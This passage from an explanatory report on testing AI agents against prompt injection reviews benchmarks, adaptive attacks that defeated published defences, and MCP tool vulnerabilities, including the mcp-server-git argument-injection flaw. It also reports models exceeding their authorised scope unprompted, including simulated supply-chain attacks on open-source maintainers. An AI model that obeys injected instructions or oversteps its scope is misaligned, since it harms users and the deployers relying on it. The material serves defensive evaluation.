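| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | – | 20.8% |

The gap between Anthropic's models and the rest is wide and consistent with the earlier rankings. However, Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their models so that they can improve the models. Training on those attacks makes a model better, but it will improve the model's score on similar attacks more than its resistance to unfamiliar ones.

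The same model can also do much worse on another test. In the table, single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeed 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports from the model's system card that an automated attacker, which adapts its text to the target, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered that to 2.09%. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is for Anthropic's own software. The retailer runs its own harness and may not get the same protection.

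TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which show low failure rates for attacks through the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and external content. Zou and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025, with success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. OpenAI also says that its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks come from users, so the retailer can't tell from that claim how Astra handles an instruction hidden in a ticket.

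Some deployers prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Reflection tested 11 of them, including its own model, Beam, with a single fixed message written to look as if it came from the user. On one of its two test sets, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.0% for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 43.4% for Inkling 1T. Beam, at 3.1%, did worse than several rivals, so Reflection doesn't appear to have chosen a test that favors its own model.

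Reflection then added a short policy to the prompt, telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. Inkling 1T's rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 32.5% to 5.2%. Against this particular message, adding the policy helped almost as much as switching to a better model, but it may not work as well against an attacker who rewrites the message. When Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario on Beam, individual attempts rarely worked, but it could still find a successful one in most scenarios.

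A low attack success rate can be misleading, because an agent that rarely completes any task is also hard to hijack. In Reflection's results, only 1.2% of the attacks on the first test set and 4.6% on the second succeeded against Nemotron 3 Ultra, but the model completed just 61% and 22% of the honest tasks. The b3 benchmark doesn't measure performance on honest tasks, so the retailer would have to look that up elsewhere.

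### What a lower rate buys against a persistent attacker

Opening a support ticket costs nothing, so an attacker can keep trying. As with test runs, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is now the chance that one attack succeeds. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
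|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |

An attacker who succeeds on 5% of attempts needs 14 tickets for a better-than-even chance of success, and one who succeeds on 0.5% needs 139. Making the model ten times as robust is worthwhile because the attacker then needs about ten times as many tickets, but anyone with a script can open 139 tickets. The retailer can also reduce $n$ by limiting how many tickets a new account may open, and it can verify that limit by reading a configuration.

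The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of the scenario and of earlier attempts. But some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In 24 of the 37 scenarios, no participant succeeded against Opus 4.5. If success in those 24 was impossible and participants spread their attempts evenly, the success rate in the other 13 would be about 1.4% per attempt. At that rate, 100 attempts at one scenario would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The average chance over all 37 scenarios would then be 27%, compared with the 39% that the formula gives.

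Measured attack success rates are also lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these rates for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates for ten and 100 would be 38% and 99%. By the same formula, Opus 5's 0.2% per attempt would give about 3% within 15 attempts, but Anthropic reports 2.0%.

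The retailer runs one agent and doesn't know whether its ticket queue resembles the 13 scenarios that people broke or the 24 that they didn't. If it resembles the 13, using the published average in the formula underestimates the risk.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chance of success. In the competition, successes against most models accumulated at a roughly steady pace, but against some models they jumped when participants discovered a template that worked widely. More capable attackers do better from the start. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several models as attackers against the same target, Gemini 4 Argon, and reports that those with stronger cybersecurity skills were generally better at getting through. Because $p$ depends on the attacker as well as the model, some researchers let the attack adapt to the defence,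 and NIST has tested repeated attempts.

An attack that works once also tends to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. An attacker who needed 139 tickets for the first success may need only two for the next. The number of customer records he gets then depends on how much each ticket can reach and how soon somebody notices.

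### What the retailer has to measure itself

Published results are good enough for removing weak models from a shortlist, and they save the retailer a lot of work. A standard sample-size calculation, set to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, shows that telling an attack success rate of 8.5% from one of 0.5% takes roughly 100 attempts on each model. Telling 1.0% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 on each. The retailer can't run many comparisons that large, and rankings of closely matched models change from test to test, so it may as well choose among the leaders on price and on how well they handle honest tickets.

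But none of the published rates is for the retailer's own agent. Bazinska and colleagues found that the best and worst models change with the type of task. The type of attack matters too. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports tests of models that write compliance paperwork from documents containing hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 did best of five models, with an average attack success rate of 10.7%, while three small open-weight models were all above 83%. Yet Sonnet 5's rate was only 2% for attacks that tried to extract data and 0% for attacks that told it to override its instructions, so some other kinds of attack must have succeeded much more often than the average.

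Customising a model can also change its robustness. *CT0* (2026) compares a model specialised for cybersecurity with a general-purpose baseline on 89 public attacks from the Gray Swan competition. The specialised model requested the attacker's chosen action more often, and it still did so after the researchers added a filter. If the retailer has a model adapted to its product catalogue, the published results for the original are only weak evidence of the adapted model's robustness.

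The retailer therefore needs a test that uses its own system prompt, tools and filters and puts the hostile text inside realistic tickets. The test should count every harmful function call, including those the agent openly reports. A few hundred attempts won't establish a failure rate of 0.5%, but they would reveal a rate of 5% and show which tools the agent misuses.

Injection results also don't show what a model does when nobody attacks it. Tests by UK AISI in September 2026 found that models differ in how often they exceed their assigned scope without an attacker. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI reported a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra, while independent evaluators saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. A model's behaviour also depends on the task. In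 Gray Swan's tests of Beam, the model stayed within its authorised scope in all five runs of a hacking exercise that it could solve that way, and went outside it in four of five runs when it couldn't. The retailer could include some honest tickets that the agent can't resolve with its permitted tools, such as a refund above the limit, and see what it tries instead.

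## Red-teaming through prompts: NIST's hijacking tests and adaptive attacks

To test its agent, the retailer needs a legitimate ticket, a goal for the attacker, and a way to check whether the agent achieved that goal. AgentDojo, a widely used public test framework from ETH Zurich, supplies all three for simulated agents. NIST built its experiments on AgentDojo, and the retailer can copy the design.

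### How AgentDojo builds a test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has tools and a state, which is the data that the tools read and change. The office suite's state includes an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, all with invented contents.

A user task is an honest request, such as asking how many appointments the user has on a certain day. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to email a security code to a stranger. The attacker's text goes somewhere that an outsider could plausibly write to and that the agent will read during the user task, such as the description of a calendar event. Every user task in a workplace is paired with every injection task there, which gives

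$$40\times 6 + 21\times 5 + 20\times 7 + 16\times 9 = 629$$

test cases for the office suite, Slack, the travel agency and the bank, in that order.

When the agent stops, ordinary code inspects the state. One function checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks whether it did what the attacker wanted. In the example, the second function looks for an email to the stranger that contains the security code.

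Reading the agent's reply isn't enough to judge the outcome of a test, because an agent can claim to have sent an email without calling the email tool, or send one without mentioning it. A tester could ask a second language model to judge the outcome, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection that fools the agent may also fool the second model.

The retailer can do the same with a copy of its systems. After Dana's test ticket, a script would check for one refund of $48 on order 4471, one email to Dana's address, and no other change. It would also catch a doubled refund on a ticket with no attack. Attack benchmarks such as InjecAgent never include attack-free cases. AgentDojo does run each user task without an attack, mainly to show whether an agent that resists every injection can still do its job.

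In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that the models they tested solved fewer than 66% of tasks when not under attack, and that attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a detector lowered the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models were easier to hijack, possibly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried. These success rates come from general-purpose attacks that were not tailored to the model. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a defence can easily stop any specific attack without being robust, so they made the attacks in their test replaceable.

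### NIST's experiments on a 2024 model

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by NIST's CAISI in January 2025, reports tests of an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of AgentDojo's office-suite tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

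The same agent was tested both times, so a deployer who ran only the published attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of seven. The writers of the new attacks had used only the office suite, but the attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so a real attacker may not need to know the system's details.

CAISI also compared five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Downloading and running a malicious program had a high success rate and would give an attacker control of the user's computer. Stealing data in bulk had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because the harm would be so large.

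The retailer should therefore keep a separate rate for each harmful action. If hostile tickets get the agent to send an undeserved $5 voucher 20% of the time and to email out the customer table 1% of the time, the second problem is much worse, and averaging the two rates would hide it.

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It didn't rise further because some attacks rarely work on some tasks, and the attacker needs a different text for those tasks.

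Later models resist the old attacks much better. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, which comes from Google DeepMind, fixed attacks of the kind in AgentDojo had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. But attacks tailored to the model still got through. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had one language model write and refine attacks against another on 80 AgentDojo task pairs. Against GPT-5, they report an attack success rate of about 5%, and about 30% when any success in four independent attempts counts. (The two figures must count attempts differently, since four attempts at 5% each can't give more than 20%.)

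### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

A deployer can add defences around a model, and many of these have shown attack success rates close to zero in tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 such defences, choosing a method for each. Their attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker changes them in response to the defence. The attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores how far each one got, and uses the most promising to write the next ones. The researchers automated this loop in several ways and also ran it with people.

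Some of the 12 defences protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The "before" column gives each defence's results against fixed or weaker attacks, where Nasr and colleagues report them.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Before | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or adds a protective prompt | As low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both; 98% for RPO |
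| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign; 100% for StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| Filtering | A separate model flags hostile text | – | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Almost no missed attacks for Data Sentinel | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

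In the human test, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes over 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, and together they beat every one. Nasr and colleagues compared methods on a subset of the challenges, where the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios and the humans in 100%.

In the search attacks, a scenario counts as broken once the search finds one text that works, often after many failures, so these percentages don't mean that 95 of every 100 hostile tickets would succeed. The rates from the Gray Swan competitions, by contrast, count single attempts. The attackers also had unusual advantages. The automated search had access to a filter's confidence in each verdict, and the human competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and function calls. Someone who writes to the retailer sees only the reply to his ticket. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power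 because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and they say that their figures don't rank the defences.

The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on a published rate. Against fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching looked as good as the short prompt policy that Reflection tested. Nasr and colleagues consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. The retailer could run one to catch careless attackers, but it should set the database permissions as if the filter weren't there.

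### Newer defences and stronger attackers in 2026

People who train models have responded mainly by adding adaptive attackers to the training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. OpenAI says that using this attacker made GPT-5.6 "highly robust", but GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than Anthropic's models in figures published by Anthropic. OpenAI also says that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns. *CoDeL* (2026) likewise develops attack and defence together, and it cites two other 2026 training methods aimed at adaptive injection.

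Attackers have improved as well. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Google DeepMind researchers gave 16 agents a total of 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best results. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks in 66 scenarios, the most of the seven models tested. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each resisted in one, although both had a perfect score on one of Reflection's fixed-message test sets.

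Part of that gap may come from the choice of goals. In the Google DeepMind scenarios, the attacker tries to trigger a harmless but irrelevant function call, such as logging someone's blood pressure when the task is to book a tutor. A model might have refused a harmful call. The researchers chose harmless goals to measure whether a model ignores instructions in the wrong place, separately from whether it recognises danger. They also switched off the protections that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models, so a deployed Gemini agent could do better. Still, the results for Kimi and DeepSeek leave little doubt that a perfect score against one message is poor evidence of robustness.

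Controls outside the model have done better in the few tests that exist. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in the application's code, which inspected each reply before sending it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code can do this most easily when the forbidden text can be specified exactly. The retailer could block any reply containing an order number that doesn't belong to the customer, but a paraphrase of someone else's complaint would be harder to detect.

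*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks every function call against rules about what the agent may do. On three AgentDojo workplaces, Progent lowered the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get past Progent did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%.

That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary attack, probably because disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. The agent ran on a small model, the study hasn't been peer reviewed, and its authors' company builds products on this approach. The protection also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many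 model calls. Much of that increase came from having a language model write and update the rules. A refund limit that a programmer writes once doesn't need those extra calls, and there is no rule-writing model for an attacker to manipulate.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the retailer picks a robust model, adds a filter and sends its agent 300 hostile tickets, and none of them works. It can then say with 95% confidence, using the bound from the first section, that such attacks succeed less than about 1% of the time. One success in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

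A bound of 1% is weak protection against someone who keeps trying. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the retailer would need an attack success rate of about 0.05% or less, and showing this takes roughly 5,800 trials without a successful attack.

The calculation also needs independent trials. If the 300 tickets are 20 attack texts sent 15 times each, and each text either always works on this agent or never does, the retailer has tested only 20 attacks, and the bound is about 14%.

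Even with 300 different texts, the result applies only to the kind of attacks that the tester drew from. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a test can overstate robustness if it omits a technique for constructing the injected text, however well it adapts its attacks within the other techniques. In the Google DeepMind experiments, for example, Gemini 4 Argon withstood all 15,000 attempts by Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 in each of the 100 scenarios. Treating these as independent trials would put the success rate below 0.02%. When the researchers then used Gemini 4 Argon itself as the attacker, the same number of attempts succeeded in 13 of the scenarios.

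An attack's success also depends on where the hostile text enters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, gave 13 models identical hostile text either in a tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two placements. For most models, testing only the output missed little, with a median underestimate of 1.4 percentage points. But the retailer doesn't know in advance whether its model is one of the exceptions, so if it uses tools whose descriptions somebody else writes, it should test those descriptions as well as the ticket text.

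A test can also show zero successful attacks because the test itself is broken. Narisetty and colleagues saw no successful attacks in the office suite, even with Progent switched off. In the case they traced, the hostile text did reach the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question. But when they asked the agent directly to carry out the six injection goals, it managed only three. For the other three, a failed attack is little evidence of resistance to injection, because the agent couldn't have done the harm anyway. Hofer and colleagues found that some models refuse to write attacks, so a retailer that automated its testing with such a model could get a clean result even if its own agent were vulnerable.

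Before trusting a result of zero successful attacks, the retailer should openly ask the agent in a test copy of the system to perform each harmful action, and confirm from the logs that the hostile text reached the agent. It could also temporarily remove a defence and check that some attacks then succeed.

### What prompt-level tests are good for

Testing whole tickets can reveal harmful sequences of tool calls that reviewers miss when they examine tools one at a time. Suppose a reviewer has approved `send_email` because it writes only to the address on file. Another team has added `update_contact`, which changes that address for any customer number it receives. A hostile ticket could make the agent replace Dana's address with the attacker's, and the next email about her order would go to the attacker. Both tools work as their programmers intended. A reviewer who read them together might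 spot the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tools. An inventive tester can find a harmful combination without listing them all.

Tests can also confirm that a limit holds in the running system. The retailer may have verified that one credential can't read other customers' orders, while the deployed agent still uses an older one that can. A tester can check this without fooling the model, by having the harness issue the forbidden function call directly and seeing whether the database refuses it. One refusal is better evidence about that limit than hundreds of tickets that the model happened to ignore.

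After a model update, the retailer can rerun a saved set of attacks. With 300 attempts before and 300 after, it would usually detect a rise in the success rate from 2% to 8%, but it would usually miss one from 0.5% to 1%. The saved set needs new attacks from time to time. In CAISI's experiments, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, and a retailer with only those attacks would have concluded that the update was a large improvement.

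No number of such tests can prove that an agent is safe from injection. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How informative that failure is depends on how hard the testers tried. The retailer should therefore record who attacked the agent, for how long, with which techniques and with what knowledge of its defences, not just "no successes in 300 attempts". A clean result also doesn't reduce the harm a successful injection could do, which depends on the agent's permissions.

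### Testing the deployment around the model

Some practitioners therefore start their tests by assuming that an injection has already worked. In Help Net Security's November 2026 interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, KloudStax chief technology officer Vinay Thakker recommends measuring how far a hijacked agent gets, which controls hold, and how long it takes anyone to notice. This is one practitioner's opinion, without measurements, but it fits the experiments. The Google DeepMind researchers also conclude that effective defence shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone.

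Thakker would automate tests for the known routes, such as an agent reading its own credentials or contacting a server that isn't on the approved list, and run them whenever someone adds a tool or a connection. Human testers can then look for routes that no test covers. Nasr and colleagues say human testers should know the details of every defence. Google describes a similar mix for Gemini in its Workspace products, where specialist teams simulate attacks and the company keeps a catalogue of new ones.

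The retailer also needs to know whether its staff would notice a successful attack. Thakker suggests a tabletop exercise, in which the staff talk through an imagined incident. He warns against rehearsing an obvious one, such as one he saw, in which agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud services in 36 hours. A hijacked agent is more likely to keep reading the data it always reads.

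In Thakker's example, a support agent handles a ticket with hidden instructions, and over the next week it leaks other customers' records a few at a time in its replies to the attacker. The organiser first reveals a customer's complaint, then an odd pattern in the logs, and finally the ticket. At each stage, the staff have to decide what to do based only on what they know so far, including whether they can stop this agent without shutting down customer support. Thakker would then ask how they know the attack is over. If the agent has saved the attacker's instruction in its memory or in a reply template, the next session will pick it up, even after someone has replaced the credentials.

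## Tool and function-call interfaces: the MCP vulnerability records

The damage a harmful function call does depends on the tool that receives it. Tools are ordinary software, and a reviewer can find many of their flaws by reading the code or calling the tool directly, without involving the model. Public vulnerability records for MCP show which flaws to look for first.

### From 119 records to 24

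A CVE record is a numbered public entry for a security flaw in a particular product. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mention MCP and found 119. Removing duplicates and reserved or rejected entries left 108. Of these, 72 used the abbreviation for something else (such as chip packaging or a Linux driver), eight mentioned the protocol only in passing, and four were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24 records.

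The table below shows the number of those 24 records by type and component, using He and colleagues' label for each record. A client is the part of the agent's program that connects to MCP servers, and an SDK (software development kit) is a shared library for building clients and servers.

| Type of flaw | Servers | Clients | SDKs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection: outside input becomes part of a command that the computer runs | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
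| Path traversal: a caller reaches files outside the permitted folder | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Remote code execution: an outsider runs a program of his own | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

He and colleagues trace 18 of the 24 to missing input validation, meaning that the software used a value without checking it properly. None of the six cases they studied closely required a new attack technique.

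They label eight of the 13 flaws in clients and SDKs as command injection or remote code execution, which doesn't support their claim that these flaws tend to be of other kinds, such as hard-coded credentials. A retailer that reviews only its MCP servers would miss the flaws in clients and SDKs.

He and colleagues rate 14 of the flaws Critical and seven High, but some of these ratings look too high. They rate all three flaws in Anthropic's mcp-server-git Critical. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, scores one of them 6.3, or Medium. The Hacker News (2026) gives the same flaw 8.1 on the older version of the scale, which is High, and 6.4 on the newer one.

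The sample is also small, and it includes only flaws that somebody looked for and published. The selection depends on judgement, too. A similar search by Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), described in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, returned 116 records. They kept 35, all about open-source MCP servers, while He and colleagues have 11 server records. Shi and colleagues then found 18 more flaws in bug reports on GitHub, so a deployer who follows only CVE records would miss some known problems. In 43 of their 53 flaws (81%), untrusted input reached a sensitive operation such as a system command or a database query. That agrees with the 18 of 24, although the two collections overlap.

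### Scans of thousands of servers

He and colleagues maintain an expanded version of their original 24-record dataset. But a scan of many servers gives a better idea of how common such flaws are than a longer list of disclosures does.

*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, reports a scan by the security company Trend Micro of about 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories. An AI agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. The researchers had another model recheck a random sample of 2,287 of those, which left 438. They reviewed these by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable. SQL injection, in which input changes the meaning of a database query, was the most common type, followed by remote code execution and path traversal.

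They estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the repositories contain an exploitable vulnerability, with a best guess of about 770, which they get by multiplying 4.1% (93 out of 2,287) by 19,000 repositories. But 4.1% is a share of flagged findings, so they should have multiplied it by the 15,000 findings, which gives about 610 vulnerabilities. Fewer than 610 repositories would be affected, because some have several vulnerabilities. The rechecking model may have rejected real vulnerabilities, which would raise the number.

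Other scans give different rates because they count different things. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers that change without notice, cites an analysis of 1,899 open-source servers in which 7.2% had general vulnerabilities. A retailer can't infer its own risk from any of these figures, but most servers in these scans had no confirmed flaw, and most of the flaws found were of familiar kinds.

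### How mcp-server-git passed on what the model wrote

Git tracks versions of files in a folder called a repository. Anthropic's mcp-server-git lets an agent use Git. A deployer can start the server with a setting that names the one repository the agent may work on. A researcher at the security company Cyata found the first flaws by reading the server's code, according to the company's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*.

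Each function call to the server includes a `repo_path` argument that specifies which repository to use. The server opened whatever path the model supplied without checking it against the repository named in the setting. An agent meant to work on one project could therefore read any repository the server's account could open. A reviewer who checked only the configuration would have seen the restriction and assumed it worked.

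Another tool, `git_init`, made this worse because it could turn any folder on the computer into a repository, and the other tools could then read the files in it.

The argument injection was in `git_diff`, which compares versions of files. The model supplies a `target` argument, which should name a version, and the server passed it unchanged to git's command line. Git treats a value that starts with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options writes the result to a file of the caller's choice. A request to compare two versions could therefore overwrite a file unrelated to the project.

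He et al. describe this flaw as letting an attacker run shell commands and advise programmers to avoid the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The official record classes it as argument injection. Avoiding the shell wouldn't have fixed this, because git would still have treated the value as an option.

Cyata used these flaws to run code, but only by combining the git server with a tool that could write files. The attacker could use that tool to write git's configuration, which can make git run a program. Many coding agents had both tools.

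GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists the repairs. Anthropic removed `git_init`, since the server only needs to work on existing repositories. For `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, which shared a problem, the server now rejects any value that starts with a hyphen and checks that the value names a real version before running git. The path repair, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) also describes, follows any links to find the true locations of the permitted and requested repositories, and refuses the call unless the requested one is inside the permitted one.

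After these repairs, `git_add`, which selects files to save in the repository, still accepted files from outside it until version 2026.1.14. Deployers need that version or later to have all four fixes.

Cyata first reported the missing path check on June 24, 2025, and the reply the next day classed the report as merely informative. Anthropic accepted it in September and committed a fix on December 17. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) describes the same kind of mistake, an argument injection, in a different server, git-mcp-server, in September 2026. Its severity score is 8.7, compared with 6.3 for the Anthropic flaw, partly because the scorers disagreed on whether an attack needs a user to take part. Severity scores are therefore a poor way for the retailer to decide which tool to review first.

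### Which flaws an attacker can use without the model

An attacker needs some way to get a harmful argument to the tool. If an MCP server is open to the internet and doesn't require a credential, the attacker can send the function call directly. But mcp-server-git usually runs on the user's own computer, where a stranger can't call it. The attacker has to plant text that the agent will read, such as a project's README, and hope that the model writes the harmful argument. He et al. say that server flaws can be exploited directly, without a model, which is true of exposed servers but not of a local one like mcp-server-git.

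Attackers can also exploit flaws in the client. In Dive, a desktop program for connecting agents to MCP servers, a crafted link could add an attacker's server without enough confirmation from the user. The attacker needed the user to open the link but did not need to manipulate the model.

| Flaw | How the attacker reaches it | Must he manipulate the model? | Cheapest way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
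| SQL injection in an exposed server with no login | Sends the call himself | No | Reading code, or direct calls |
| Argument injection in a local git server | Plants text for the agent to read | Yes | Reading code, or direct calls |
| Client that adds servers from a link | Gets a user to open the link | No | Testing the client |
| Hostile tool description | Publishes or alters a tool | Yes | Reading the description |
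| Harmful combination of sound tools | Plants text for the agent to read | Yes | Tracing where data can go, then prompts |

A tester can call a local tool directly even though the attacker can't. The tester can call `git_diff` once with a `target` that starts with a hyphen and see whether the server rejects it. A tester who works through prompts has to wait for the model to write such a value. If it never does, the tester doesn't know whether the server would have rejected the value. The model may have refused to write it, and the retailer's next model may not refuse.

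Software can do much of this work. Static analysis tools examine code without running it and can trace where an input goes. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) applies one of them, CodeQL, to open-source MCP servers. Fuzzing means sending a program many malformed or unexpected values to see how it responds. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) fuzzed 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026, using a program that sends MCP messages directly, without a language model. It sent malformed messages, paths that lead out of the permitted folder, and internal addresses for the server to fetch. One server took 11.9 seconds to answer a request for an internal address, compared with 0.3 seconds normally, which suggests it tried to connect.

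Padilla reports 68 vulnerabilities. He also found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access. Some of these used keys or fixed tokens instead, so they weren't all open to anyone. Only one round of scanning recorded whether servers required a credential, and in that round 106 of 464 offered tools without one. Padilla works alone and his paper is a preprint, but he released the program, so others can repeat the tests.

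A fuzzer that looked only for crashes and error messages would have missed the `git_diff` flaw, because the call could look like an ordinary comparison with an empty result while git overwrote a file. To catch such flaws, the tester has to define what must never happen (here, any change to files outside the repository) and check for it after each call.

AI code review is easy to start but produces many false alarms. Of the 438 findings that Oliveira and Fiser checked by hand, 56% were irrelevant in context. For example, the reviewing agent flagged a caller's ability to write to a database when another part of the code already allowed it. The retailer knows what its tools are supposed to do and has far fewer of them, so it could sort through its findings much faster.

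Shi and colleagues propose adding warnings to the tool's description, without changing its code, and having the model reconsider each call. In tests on GPT-4o, this lowered the attack success rate from 57% to 0.04%. All 792 test prompts were malicious, so the result doesn't show how many legitimate requests the warnings would block. Without the reconsideration step, a warning about the wrong kind of flaw worked nearly as well as the right one (attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 6.7%), so general caution may explain much of the effect. The protection also depends on the model, like the prompt defences that adaptive attackers broke. It could still be useful while a deployer waits for a repair, which took 37 days on average in their sample. Four of the 41 repairs they examined left the flaw exploitable, so the retailer should repeat the failing call after installing an update.

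### What a review of the code misses

A tool can pass all these checks and still be dangerous, because the model also reads text that never runs as code, such as the tool's description. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a "fact of the day" tool had hostile instructions in its description that made the agent send out a user's WhatsApp history. The agent got the history through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. This was possible because the model sees the descriptions from all connected servers together.

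Someone checking for command injection will see such a description as just text. The reviewer has to read it the way the model will, as a possible instruction. Acharya and Gupta cite a benchmark in which attacks through tool definitions succeeded against o1-mini 72.8% of the time. They suggest that models that are better at following instructions are more vulnerable. However, o1-mini is an old model, so its rate isn't a guide to current ones.

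The server's owner can also change a tool's description or code after the retailer has approved it. The postmark-mcp package, for example, began copying users' emails to an outsider after an update. None of the three benchmarks that Acharya and Gupta compared fully tests for changes after approval.

Indirect injection can also arrive through a trustworthy tool whose code is correct, as when `find_orders` returns a delivery note that contains instructions to the agent. Rejecting every note that looks like an instruction would also reject legitimate ones such as "please leave the parcel with my neighbour". Ordinary software can mishandle tool output as well. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes a flaw in the MCP library for Python in which a client, while checking the format of a tool's result, fetched web addresses that the server had chosen. Because this flaw doesn't depend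 on a model, a code review could find it.

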